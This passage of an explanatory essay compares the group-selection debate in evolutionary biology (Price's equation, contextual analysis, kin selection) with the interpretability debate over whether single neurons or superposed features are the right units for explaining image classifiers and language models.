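Carriers rise from 50 to 54.5 per cent. Average fitness is 11.6 in group 1 and 10.4 in group 2, so Price's between-group term is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and the within-group term is 0.32. On Price and Hamilton's reading, group selection accounts for more than a third of the change. Contextual analysis attributes all 0.5 to the individual trait, because β₂ is zero.

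Elliott Sober used an example of this kind in 1984, with height as the trait. Okasha points out that most biologists would see no group selection in it, because one can predict the change without knowing who lives in which group. George Williams had made a similar point about deer. A herd of fast deer does better than a herd of slow ones, but if deer became fast because speed helps individual deer survive, the herd's success is only a by-product.

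Price's formula also works, as Okasha notes, if the investigator draws the groups arbitrarily. Suppose someone assigns the same 200 runners on paper to two groups with 50 carriers each. The between-group term drops to zero. If one group instead contains all the carriers and the other all the non-carriers, the term rises to 0.5, the whole change, even though each organism's speed and number of offspring are the same as before. Contextual analysis also has trouble with this last grouping, because each organism's z equals its group's Z, and a regression cannot separate the effects of two variables that always have the same value.

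Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, conclude that two different sets of causes can give the same between-group term. A trait that gave its carrier 4 extra offspring and did nothing for anyone else would have a between-group term of 4 × 0.09 = 0.36, the same as altruism. The equation is an identity, true of any population, but its terms can be filled in only after the offspring have been counted, so it cannot predict them. In Okasha and Otsuka's analogy, sorting the money in a purse into coins and notes takes no further knowledge, but finding out where it came from does. Attributing a change to group selection is like finding out where the money came from.

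Contextual analysis cannot find causes by itself. Suppose that altruists still leave 1 fewer offspring each but do nothing for their neighbours, and that group 1 happens to live in a richer place, where everybody leaves 3 more offspring. The four fitnesses are again 13, 14, 10 and 11, so contextual analysis again gives +0.45 for the group, although the altruists have no effect on their group. Okasha therefore treats a non-zero β₂ as necessary but not sufficient for group selection.

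We could distinguish the two explanations by replacing 40 of group 1's 80 altruists with selfish organisms while leaving the group where it is. A selfish member that used to leave 14 offspring would then leave 12 if altruists help their neighbours, but still 14 if the rich site was responsible. Sober's criterion for group selection rests on the same idea, that an organism of a given type would have a different chance of surviving and reproducing in a group with a different make-up. The experimenter has to change only the make-up, because moving an altruist from group 1 to group 2 would lower its fitness under both explanations.

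### Cases that embarrass contextual analysis

Contextual analysis gives an odd result when every group produces the same number of offspring, which biologists call soft selection. Suppose food limits each group to 1,200 offspring, and large animals take more of the food than small ones. Let z now be 1 for a small animal, and let

w = 12 − z + Z.

A small animal leaves 11.8 offspring in the group where 80 per cent are small, and 11.2 in the other group, where it has more large competitors. Average fitness is exactly 12 in both groups.

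| Trait | Price: between groups | Price: within groups | Contextual: group | Contextual: individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | +0.36 | −0.16 | +0.45 | −0.25 |
| Running speed | +0.18 | +0.32 | 0 | +0.50 |
| Small size, fixed group output | 0 | −0.16 | +0.09 | −0.25 |

Okasha works through a similar population of fifty organisms in five groups, where contextual analysis gives +0.14 for the group and −0.35 for the individual. It seems strange to speak of selection between groups that do equally well, and Richard Lewontin argued in 1970 that selection at any level requires differences in fitness at that level. But an animal's companions do affect how many offspring it has.

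Okasha's answer is that "group fitness" has two meanings. It can be the average number of offspring organisms per member, as in all the examples here, or the number of new groups that a group founds. Biologists need the average per member to explain why one kind of organism becomes more common. To explain why one kind of group becomes more common, they need to count new groups, and Lewontin's principle certainly holds in that case. Okasha prefers contextual analysis on balance but admits that no argument can be decisive, because anyone may stipulate what "group selection" means. Some reasons for a stipulation can still be better than others. A definition that counts the runners as a case of group selection loses the distinction that made biologists interested in groups.

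Contextual analysis does worse when applied to genes, with each organism treated as a "group" of two alleles. Suppose AA organisms pass on 16 gene copies, AB organisms 12 and BB organisms 8, and the 12 copies from an AB organism are 8 A and 4 B. Every A then leaves 8 copies and every B leaves 4, whatever its partner. Contextual analysis therefore attributes all the selection to the gene level, although AA organisms pass on twice as many copies as BB organisms. Price's equation gives the more sensible answer that selection also acts between organisms. Okasha's explanation is that a group's fitness comes from its members' reproduction, whereas a gene copy leaves descendants only because its organism reproduces. Lloyd's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Okasha's later work, concludes that neither method is right in every case.

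Bourrat (2024), in *Independence and the Levels of Selection*, rejects both methods as they stand. Bourrat argues that if selection at two levels can act in opposite directions, it should be possible to change its strength at one level without changing it at the other. Bourrat takes two groups of two organisms whose fitness is the sum of z and Z, and lowers one organism's trait from 2 to 1 while keeping its number of offspring the same. In contextual analysis, the strength of individual selection falls from 0.25 to 0.15, as it should, but that of group selection rises from 0.25 to 0.85. This kind of change also alters both terms in Price's equation.

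The test puts contextual analysis at a disadvantage because the altered organism no longer follows the fitness rule that the regression is supposed to recover. With only four organisms, one exception changes the whole fit. Changing the rule itself gives a different result. If the cost of altruism in the two groups of 100 rises from 1 to 2, contextual analysis gives −0.50 instead of −0.25 for the individual and still gives +0.45 for the group. In Price's equation both terms change, to +0.27 between groups and −0.32 within them. Contextual analysis can therefore separate the individual and group levels, at least when the effects of an organism's type and its group are additive.

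The effects of an organism's own type and of its group on its fitness need not add together. Suppose altruists help only other altruists, so that w = 10 − z + 5zZ. Being an altruist then raises an organism's fitness by 3 in group 1 and makes no difference to it in group 2. Because the effect of being an altruist depends on the group, we can't divide an altruist's success into a part due to its own type and a part due to its companions, just as we can't divide a rectangle's area into a part due to its width and a part due to its height. Okasha and Otsuka make the general point that the contributions of several causes need not be separable into a sum.

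### What is fact and what is convention

Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson argued in 2002 that group selection is more than a way of speaking, even though the same change can be divided in different ways. Concluding otherwise, they said, confuses two kinds of pluralism. Biologists may be able to represent one process in several equivalent ways, and they choose between these by convention. But nature also contains different processes, and whether group selection played a part in the evolution of a particular trait is a matter of fact.

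The arithmetic supports this reply. Whether the fitness rule contains the term 5Z is a fact about the organisms, and we could find out by replacing some of the altruists. Whether to assign the overlap of 0.09 to the group or to the individual is a bookkeeping choice, as long as one states the method used. When the effects interact, the exact shares may be a matter of convention even though it is a fact that the group has an effect. The same dispute can therefore contain both a substantive question and a conventional one, and a good argument about one doesn't settle the other.

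Sober and Wilson do not define a group in their reply, but in earlier work they counted organisms as a group only if their traits affect one another's fitness. An animal could therefore belong to one group for body size and another for parental care. By this definition the runners do not form groups, and Price's equation no longer indicates group selection among them. The small animals still form groups, so the two methods still give different answers about soft selection. In *Facts, Conventions, and the Levels of Selection*, Bourrat also argues that levels of selection are objective features of the world, and uses functional units to identify the genuine ones.

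### Kin selection as another description

Many biologists explain altruism without mentioning groups. Relatives share genes, so an organism that helps its relatives often helps other carriers of the gene that makes it helpful. Hamilton summed up this idea, called kin selection, in the rule that altruism spreads if rb > c. The term c is the fitness the altruist loses, b is the fitness others gain, and r, the relatedness, measures how much more likely a recipient of help is to be an altruist if it belongs to an altruist's group or family than if it belongs to a non-altruist's.

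The rule gives the right answer for the two groups of 100. The average altruist lives in a group with 68 per cent altruists, counting itself, and the average selfish organism in a group with 32 per cent. The difference, 0.36, is r. (That it equals Price's between-group term is a coincidence.) With b = 5 and c = 1, rb is 1.8, which is larger than 1, so altruism spreads. Multiplying by the variance of z gives the size of the change as well:

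Var(z) × (rb − c) = 0.25 × (1.8 − 1) = 0.2.

The benefit term in this sum, 0.25 × 1.8, is 0.45. Contextual analysis gave the same figure for group selection, so biologists can attribute this effect either to the group or to helping kin.

Hamilton had derived a result of this type by 1975, and many biologists now regard kin and group selection as two mathematical frameworks for one process, with the choice between them purely a matter of convention. An essay from Oxford University Press (2015) finds much to recommend this view but argues that the equivalence is only formal, because two frameworks that usually both give a correct expression for the change may not describe its causes equally well. *Are kin and group selection rivals or friends?* makes the same objection and adds that Hamilton knew the result hid some biologically important distinctions.

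For example, the r of 0.36 could arise because siblings stay near their birthplace and help whoever lives next door, with no boundaries between groups. It could also arise because unrelated altruists seek each other out and form closed colonies. Both populations satisfy the same inequality, but they would respond differently if young animals began to disperse more widely or if colonies began to admit strangers. Birch (2018) argues in *Kin selection, group selection, and the varieties of population structure* that kin and group selection differ by degree in how the population is structured, so there may be no sharp line between them. The two sums are equal in either case, so a biologist who wants only the total change can use whichever formula is easier, but one who wants to know why altruists end up among altruists has to study the population.

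### Question, intervention, independence

These arguments, together with those about the sickle-cell gene, supply three tests for any choice between units of analysis.

The question test is to check whether rival descriptions answer the same question, since they compete only if they do. It comes from Lloyd's division of the units-of-selection problem into four questions. It also applies to Okasha's two meanings of group fitness, because a biologist who counts new organisms and one who counts new groups are explaining different things.

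When they do answer the same question, the intervention test is whether they predict different results for some experiment. This is Sober's argument about moving an organism to another group, extended to units in general. The choice is substantive if such an experiment exists, as it does for the helpful altruists and the rich site. It is conventional if no such experiment is possible, as the algebra shows for the rotated linear network.

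The independence test comes from Lloyd's objection that gene-level models get their numbers from genotypes. A description passes if it can be built without information from the rival it is meant to replace. Suppose an account of altruism mentions no groups and says only that altruists leave 12.4 offspring and selfish organisms 11.6. It correctly predicts the rise to 51.7 per cent. But if each group had contained 50 altruists, altruists would have left 11.5 offspring and selfish organisms 12.5, and altruism would have declined. Choosing the right figures requires knowing how the organisms are grouped. The account's success is therefore no evidence that groups are dispensable, because its averages already contain the information about groups.

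The tests can give conflicting results. For example, no experiment distinguishes the genic account of the sickle-cell gene from the genotypic account, but the genic account depends on the genotypic one for its numbers.

Evolutionary biology and interpretability also differ in what they explain. Biologists want to know why the frequency of a trait or allele changes from one generation to the next, while a researcher studying a trained network usually wants to know how a fixed system turns an input into an output. The network's neurons do not reproduce, so fitness and the distinction between replicators and interactors have no obvious counterparts, and there is no change between generations for Price's equation to divide into components. Explaining training is closer to the biological case because training changes the network over time, but the training algorithm adjusts a single set of weights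 and does not have to select among competing copies.

This difference makes the intervention test easier to carry out on networks. A biologist can rarely put the same animals through the same season twice with only their companions changed, whereas a researcher can run a network on the same input as often as needed and alter one activation each time. The hard part is deciding what to alter. Biologists who argue about group selection mostly agree on what an organism is and can count how many there are. In a network, researchers often dispute whether the proposed parts exist, and changing a direction in activation space may change several candidate features at once.

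## The cat-and-car neuron in an image classifier

The best-known dispute over whether a network's proposed parts exist began with neuron 4e:55 (number 55 in the late layer 4e) in InceptionV1, the image classifier that also contains the curve detectors. In 2020 Olah and colleagues reported that the neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and denied that these have anything in common. When they optimised images to excite it, they saw a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature".

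Neuron 4e:55 became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several unrelated things. InceptionV1 also has a neuron that combines the outputs of two sets of detectors, for dog heads facing left and facing right. The two views look different, but both are dog heads, so Olah and colleagues count this neuron as an ordinary detector. Whether 4e:55 is polysemantic therefore depends on what counts as related, and much of the later disagreement is about this.

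Polysemantic neurons make it hard to explain a network neuron by neuron. A weight from a curve detector to a circle detector is easy to interpret, because curves are evidence for circles. If each neuron instead has five unrelated meanings, the weight connects 25 pairs of meanings, and its value doesn't show which pairs matter. Olah and colleagues hoped that researchers could "unfold" such neurons into pure ones, or train networks without polysemantic neurons.

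### A car among the dog neurons

The same article described a circuit that seemed to explain why polysemantic neurons form. Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1's car detector, in layer 4c, fed into a number of neurons in the next layer that seemed mainly to detect dogs, rather than into another car detector. Since the network already had a clean car neuron and then mixed that neuron's signal into dog neurons, they argued that the mixing, which they called superposition, was no accident. It saves neurons, and it does little harm if cars and dogs rarely appear together, because a later layer can separate them again.

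A later layer can detect cars from the outputs of "dog" neurons, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose three dog neurons output (1, 1, 1) for a dog and (1, 1, 0) for a car. A later neuron with the weights 1, 1 and −2 receives 0 from the dog and 2 from the car, so it detects cars even though none of the three dog neurons does. A later neuron with the weights 1, 1 and 0 receives 2 in both cases, so its output is the same for both. The network can use the car information hidden among the dog neurons only if it contains later neurons that, like the first, respond differently to cars and dogs.

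### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce superposition in a very small network. The network compresses a list of features x into a shorter vector h = Wx, then tries to recover the list:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Wᵀ is the matrix W with its rows and columns exchanged. Each column of W is the direction along which the network both stores and reads back one feature.

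Suppose there are three features and h has only two coordinates. Three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles, but they can be 120 degrees apart, as with (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The overlap between any two is the cosine of 120 degrees, which is −0.5. If the first feature has the value 1 and the others are 0, the readings along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative readings are interference. With the biases b at zero, the ReLU sets them to 0 and leaves the first reading at 1.

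| Features with value 1 | Readings before the ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature is recovered exactly. When two are active, each reduces the other's recovered value by half, and when all three are active, they cancel completely.

Whether this is a good bargain depends on sparsity, that is, on how rarely the features are active. Let each feature be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the rest. The alternative to the triangle is to give two features an axis each, drop the third, and always guess its average value, p. The average squared error of that guess is p(1 − p). The triangle makes an error of 0.5 when exactly two features are active and an error of 3 when all three are, which averages out at

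3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + p³ × 3 = 1.5p² + 1.5p³.

The triangle has a smaller error than dropping a feature whenever p is below 1/3. Its error is about 65 times smaller if each feature is active one time in a hundred, but more than twice as large if each is active half the time. This is because the error from dropping a feature grows with p, while the main error from superposition grows with p², the chance that two features are active at once.

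The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained behaved in the same way. With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on dense data (where features are nearly always active) stored the two most important features at right angles and ignored the other three. A network trained on sparse data stored more than two. Without the ReLU, a network never stored more than two, however sparse the data. The tradeoff improves in spaces with many dimensions, because a space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles but exponentially many that are nearly at right angles.

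In such a network, the right units are the feature directions rather than single coordinates. The example has three of these directions because the experimenters put exactly three features into the data, and the output layer projects h onto each one. The first coordinate of h is x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃, so a value of −0.5 could mean that either the second or the third feature is active. Elhage and colleagues suggested that real networks may likewise be noisy simulations of much larger networks in which every feature has its own neuron. If so, researchers would have to recover the features before they could explain the network's behaviour, and sparse autoencoders are designed to recover them.

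Elhage and colleagues also warned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Unlike 4e:55, the two coordinates of h have no nonlinearity of their own, so they resemble a transformer's residual stream more than a layer of neurons. Elhage and colleagues did find that small networks can also compute absolute values in superposition, but they described this as a limited case. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that well-trained transformers put features in superposition in the residual stream and not in the neurons, because compression is needed more in the stream and superposition everywhere would produce too much interference. The toy model therefore shows that superposition can happen and when it is useful, but not that the cat-and-car neuron is an example of it.

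### The V shape and the front view

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote the 2020 article, withdrew its interpretation of both cases. Cammarata's informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, presented as a working hypothesis, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. A report by the Chinese technology outlet 雷峰网, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, gives details of the new readings.

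According to the essay, neuron 4e:55 detects a V shape. Its output rises for the pointed face of a fox, a burst of flame, the tapering front of a car and the V-shaped jets of a fireboat, and falls for round objects like balls and wheels. Cammarata blames the older tools for the mistake. ImageNet, the training set for InceptionV1, contains many photographs of cats and dogs, so optimised images tend to acquire whiskers and fur whatever the neuron detects. The new method keeps the optimised image closer to the way real photographs excite the neuron, and also examines what lowers the neuron's output.

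The flames and water jets are good evidence for the V account, because the older description gives no reason to expect them. But people who look for a common property in the images that most activate a neuron will often find one, so the V account must also predict the response to new images. Olah and colleagues tested their curve detectors on artificial drawings of curves. The same could be done here with plain V-shaped outlines that have no fur or metal, and with photographs of cats edited to make their faces look round. A neuron that detects Vs should respond to the outlines but not to the round-faced cats, while one that stores "cat" and "car" separately should do the opposite. The V account must also explain the cat legs on the original list.

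The essay's second correction is about the circuit where a car seemed to spread into dog neurons. Cammarata now says these neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and faces the camera. Dogs in ImageNet are often photographed that way and greatly outnumber cars, so optimised images of a front view turned into images of dogs. Cammarata's team traced the circuit with gradients, which measure how a small change in one neuron would affect later ones, and with ablations. They found the car signal continues into the later circuits for both cars and dogs. No later neuron uses the combination of neurons that was supposed to encode the hidden car. In terms of the invented example, some neurons have weights like 1, 1 and 0, but none have weights like 1, 1 and −2.

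This is the strongest part of the case because it concerns what the network does with the neurons and doesn't depend on how an image looks to a person. But the original claim rested on little evidence, since Olah and colleagues published only one circuit of this kind. Cammarata knows of no other published since. The lack of later examples is weaker evidence than it seems, because many researchers took superposition for granted and moved on to methods for undoing it, so few had a reason to look for more.

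### The last layer, old and new

The two famous cases were only part of the evidence against using neurons as the unit of analysis. Researchers also found almost no easily interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata attributes this to the network's design, which overloaded the deep layers, and again to weak tools. In a network of the same size, trained on the same data but with later improvements to the architecture, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret.

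The clean neurons in the modernised InceptionV1 show that a network of this size can learn ImageNet without arbitrary mixtures. They do not show what the original's neurons were doing, because the modernised version is a different network. Cammarata reports that the original architecture still produces messy deep layers when retrained.

The last layer is also not a hard test of superposition, because ImageNet has 1,000 categories and the original network's last layer has 1,024 neurons, enough for about one per category. But this also counts against the older view. If the layer had enough neurons and they still responded to unrelated things, a shortage of neurons was probably not the cause.

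Smaller networks provide a better test because they have less room. Cammarata trained versions of the modernised network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible at every size. A small version has one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one has separate neurons for particular kinds. In a more extreme experiment, which 雷峰网 describes, Cammarata cut layer 3b from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. Information cannot bypass this layer, so superposition should have appeared there if a lack of space causes it. Instead, all ten neurons were interpretable, but broader than those in the original layer. One neuron for curves and rings, for example, took the place of ten curve detectors with different orientations.

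The ten-neuron experiment is less decisive than it looks, because superposition is only worthwhile for sparse features. Layer 3b detects curves and simple shapes, which are far more common in photographs than cars or cats. The theory of Elhage and colleagues also predicts that a network will keep a few important common features and drop the rest. A fairer test would shrink a late layer, whose features are rare. The small versions of the whole network come closer to this, but the judgement that they are "broadly legible" depends on what an observer accepts as one concept.

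### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata proposes that many neurons respond to odd collections of things because of recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends its response during training from one thing to a related thing, then to something related to that. In a language model, one neuron first detected the letters "iy". Later in training it also detected "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it combined two unrelated things, because the intermediate step is easy to miss.

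In a longer example from images, a neuron that first responds to fields of rapeseed flowers starts responding to other yellow things, round things and dogs photographed among flowers, and eventually to broccoli as well. Cammarata also retrained the original InceptionV1 architecture and tracked the neurons that were hardest to interpret. They too seemed to expand from the things they already responded to into related ones.

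This explanation is hard to test because a chain of small steps can connect almost any two things, such as rapeseed and broccoli through a dog that once stood in a field of flowers. It becomes testable if it is a claim about the order in which responses appear during training. It then predicts that each new response appears after a neighbouring one, and that researchers can find the intermediate step in copies of the network saved during training. Under superposition, a second meaning could appear without such a step, because the two meanings only need to occur together rarely.

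Training the network several times from different random starting points would provide another test. Cammarata points out that a network in superposition could have combined its features in many almost equally good ways. It should therefore pair cats with cars in one run and with boats or mushrooms in another. If neurons grow by generalizing, the pairs should be similar in some respect more often than random pairs. People who don't know which pairs came from the network could judge the similarity, so that nobody can invent a connection after the fact.

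Even if we understand how a neuron came to respond as it does, it may be a poor unit for explaining the finished network. Activity in the "iy" neuron does not by itself show whether the text contained the letters or the phrase. This doesn't matter if later layers treat the two alike. If they respond differently, they must also be using other neurons, and the explanation has to include the combination.

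### Replies to the essay

Most of the reported replies address the essay's larger conclusion, that neural networks in general are much easier to understand than researchers had thought. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises several that MIT Technology Review collected. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that it gives the public an unrealistic impression, since researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it greatly changed the overall picture. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026),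 Nanda also thinks it uses the word "readable" too loosely.

These objections do not refute the new account of 4e:55. Someone can be right about one neuron in an image classifier and still be too optimistic about language models, where interference remains a concern. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call it a central issue for explaining a model's circuits in general, and not only its behaviour on one example. Cammarata accepts that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

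### A substantive choice

None of these researchers draws on the units-of-selection debate, but its question test shows that their dispute combines a question about training with one about the finished network. Recursive generalization explains how a neuron came to respond to several things, while the claim that nothing reads the hidden car is about what the finished network does with its neurons. Either could be true without the other. For example, a neuron might acquire its meanings by small, sensible steps, and later layers might still learn to separate them.

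For the finished network, the two accounts make different predictions, which an experiment could test. While the network processes a picture of an empty road, one could artificially add the pattern of activity that the car neuron produces among the "dog" neurons. If the pattern represents a hidden car, later car detectors should respond and later dog detectors should not. If it represents a "symmetrical object facing the camera", both should receive some support. The choice of unit therefore changes the predicted result of the intervention. The tracing and ablation results favour the second prediction for this circuit. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) has since applied a similar idea to language models, judging neurons by what they contribute to the output as well as by what activates them.

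The experiments on network size make it harder to say what counts as a feature. Olah and Elhage et al. have both considered defining a feature as something a network would give its own neuron if it had enough neurons. By this definition, the broad car neuron in a small network mixes several features, because a larger network has separate neurons for different kinds of car. A defender of superposition could say that the small network stores these features in superposition, while Cammarata would say that it has one coarser concept. This is only a dispute about words until someone checks whether the small network's later layers can tell the kinds of car apart. An explanation needs combinations of broad neurons if the later layers use them to distinguish the kinds, but only the single broad neuron if the later layers cannot distinguish them.

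The neuron does better on the independence test because the list of neurons comes with the network, although people or other models still have to work out what each one detects. Olah and colleagues found the supposed car direction by following the weights out of the car neuron in layer 4c, so they needed a neuron to define the feature that was meant to show the limits of neurons. In the toy model, the experimenters knew the features because they had created the data. As with the sickle-cell gene, this kind of dependence does not make a description false. But a direction then needs other evidence, and in this circuit the natural place to look was the later neurons, which did not read the combination.

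## Neurons in language models, reconsidered in 2026

The case against neurons in language models rested largely on their low scores when people or other models tried to describe them. Cammarata recalls two results from 2023. When Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer model from 0 to 14, the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

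Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found more mixed results in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They trained simple classifiers to detect properties of a text from only a few neurons, in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some properties, such as whether the text was Python code, seemed to have a dedicated neuron in the middle layers. In the early layers, single neurons responded to many unrelated phrases, and representing a compound like "social security" required a combination of them.

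In 2026 several groups went back to neurons with newer models and different experiments, and most of their results were far more favourable.

### The two sides of a gated neuron

Most recent language models use gated neurons. An ordinary neuron computes one weighted sum of its input, while a gated neuron computes two and multiplies them, after passing one through a nonlinearity:

g = w_gate · x, u = w_up · x, a = SiLU(g) × u.

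SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. A layer of neurons gated by SiLU is called a SwiGLU layer. Each neuron multiplies a fixed vector w_down by its activation a and adds the result to the residual stream. Researchers say the neuron reads with w_gate and w_up and writes with w_down.

If g is 3, SiLU(g) is about 2.9 and the gate is open. The activation is then 5.7 if u is 2, and −5.7 if u is −2. If g is −3, the gate is nearly closed, and the same values of u give activations of only −0.3 and 0.3. Unlike a ReLU neuron, a gated neuron can therefore have a strong positive or negative activation, and it writes opposite vectors in the two cases.

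Different inputs cause the two kinds of activity. When the gate is wide open, SiLU(g) is close to g, so the activation is close to

g × u = ¼[(g + u)² − (g − u)²].

In a gated MLP, a neuron's activation is large and positive for inputs that lie along w_gate + w_up, and large and negative for inputs along w_gate − w_up. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, report that these two directions are nearly at right angles, so the texts that produce positive activations may have nothing in common with those that produce negative ones. They therefore treat each neuron as two features, one for each sign, and others now do the same. Cammarata calls the two sides poles.

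### About a hundred neurons for "is" and "are"

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked how many neurons a model needs to make a verb agree with its subject. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of unfinished sentences such as "The parents" and "The parent", and measured m, the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong forms of the verb. For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs to estimate how much each neuron contributed to m. They then kept the highest-scoring neurons, replaced all the others with their average activations, and tested the result on 40 new pairs. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

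(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where M is the full model and ∅ the model with every unit replaced by its average. If the full model favours the right verb by 4 points, the averaged model by 0 and the circuit by 3.6, the faithfulness is 0.9. They also ran the opposite experiment, averaging only the circuit, which should remove the preference if the circuit contains everything relevant.

About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both measures, and about 100 were enough to control the choice of verb. The same task required roughly as many sparse autoencoder features. Tests on two Gemma 2 models gave similar results.

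Earlier comparisons favoured learned features partly because they mistakenly treated the coordinates of the MLP's output, after the multiplication by w_down, as neurons. That output belongs to the residual stream, where no nonlinearity singles out the axes. Arora and colleagues used the activations before this multiplication, and their circuits became about 100 times smaller. Changing how they estimated each neuron's contribution closed most of the remaining gap with learned features. The older results therefore showed that the residual stream's coordinates were a poor unit, but not whether neurons were also a poor unit.

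A small circuit may still be hard to interpret. For one sentence pattern, Arora and colleagues looked at the texts that most activated the important neurons. They found one neuron that responds to plural nouns in several languages and another whose negative side responds to plural subjects in English. A language model had labelled that negative side only as "direct references to objects or concepts", so a reader relying on this label would have missed why the neuron mattered.

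They also traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The circuit had 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. In most of 50 such questions, changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. Some neurons therefore have a clear role that an experiment can confirm. But the researchers chose the 23 for their clear descriptions, so we can't infer from them how clear the other 234 are.

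Even smaller groups may be enough for narrower tasks. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes nine neurons for choosing between "there is" and "there are", and seven for copying text from earlier in the prompt.

### Neurons that matter without carrying an answer

Arora and colleagues removed 12 neurons from their circuits by hand because they were active in every dataset and at many positions, and so seemed to carry no information about the task. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows how zeroing such neurons can mislead. Yavuz picked the 12 neurons that mattered most when Qwen3-0.6B answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing their activations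 with those from a different capital question also had almost no effect. Their activations were nearly the same on every question, so they could not determine which capital the model gave as its answer.

Other groups of neurons do carry specific information. Yavuz also used two-step riddles, modelled on a demonstration in Cammarata's essay where removing 18 neurons made a model answer "Simba" instead of "Scar". When the neurons chosen for these riddles were given their values from another riddle, Qwen3-1.7B did about as badly as when they were set to zero. Zeroing a neuron shows that the model relies on it being active, but testing whether it carries the answer requires replacing its value with one from a different question.

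### Silencing weak activations and simulating strong ones

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal, Cammarata and colleagues (2026) looked for three problems that could make neurons a hopeless unit of analysis. Single neurons might rarely have an identifiable role, they might respond strongly to inputs that no short description covers, or their descriptions might be too vague to predict when they fire. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each MLP layer consists of many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

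First they silenced the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations in the chosen experts on every run. The model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token) rose by 2.9 per cent, so most of these neurons' effect comes from their strongest activations. However, an average can hide damage to rare texts. The loss would rise by the same amount if the error nearly quadrupled on one typical token in a hundred and stayed the same on all the others.

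To identify a neuron's role, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output. They then grouped similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. For example, one neuron responds to Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Another model, given a description, could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is an easy comparison, because the description "American places" would score well even for a neuron that responds only to Colorado.

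Simulation is a stricter test. A model reads the description and predicts the neuron's activation on each token, and the researchers replace the real values with the predicted ones. For strong activations, this undid 73 per cent of the damage caused by silencing the neuron, where 100 per cent is the most that such a replacement could undo. The descriptions therefore capture much, but not all, of what matters about these activations. Agents could also write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which is good evidence that the descriptions do more than list familiar examples.

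The results may depend on the texts used. The blog post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) calls for tests on nonsense, on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and on prompts written to get round its safety training. This is reasonable, since people most need an explanation when a model does something unexpected.

### What counts as one job

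Cammarata's preliminary audits of another model, Qwen3-32B, suggest that roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

These figures are not directly comparable with the 1.7 per cent of 2023, because the models, the tools and the thing being counted have all changed. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, a rate of 90 per cent for poles would mean that about 81 per cent of neurons had one main function at each pole. Even those neurons would have two functions each, unless the two were related.

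The estimate also depends on how we count weak activations. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic, and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it fires 10 times at strength 8 on the Titanic and 90 times at strength 1 on the rest. If we count every firing equally, the Titanic accounts for 10 per cent of the neuron's activity. If we weight firings by strength, it accounts for 47 per cent, and if we ignore firings below half the maximum strength, it accounts for all of the activity.

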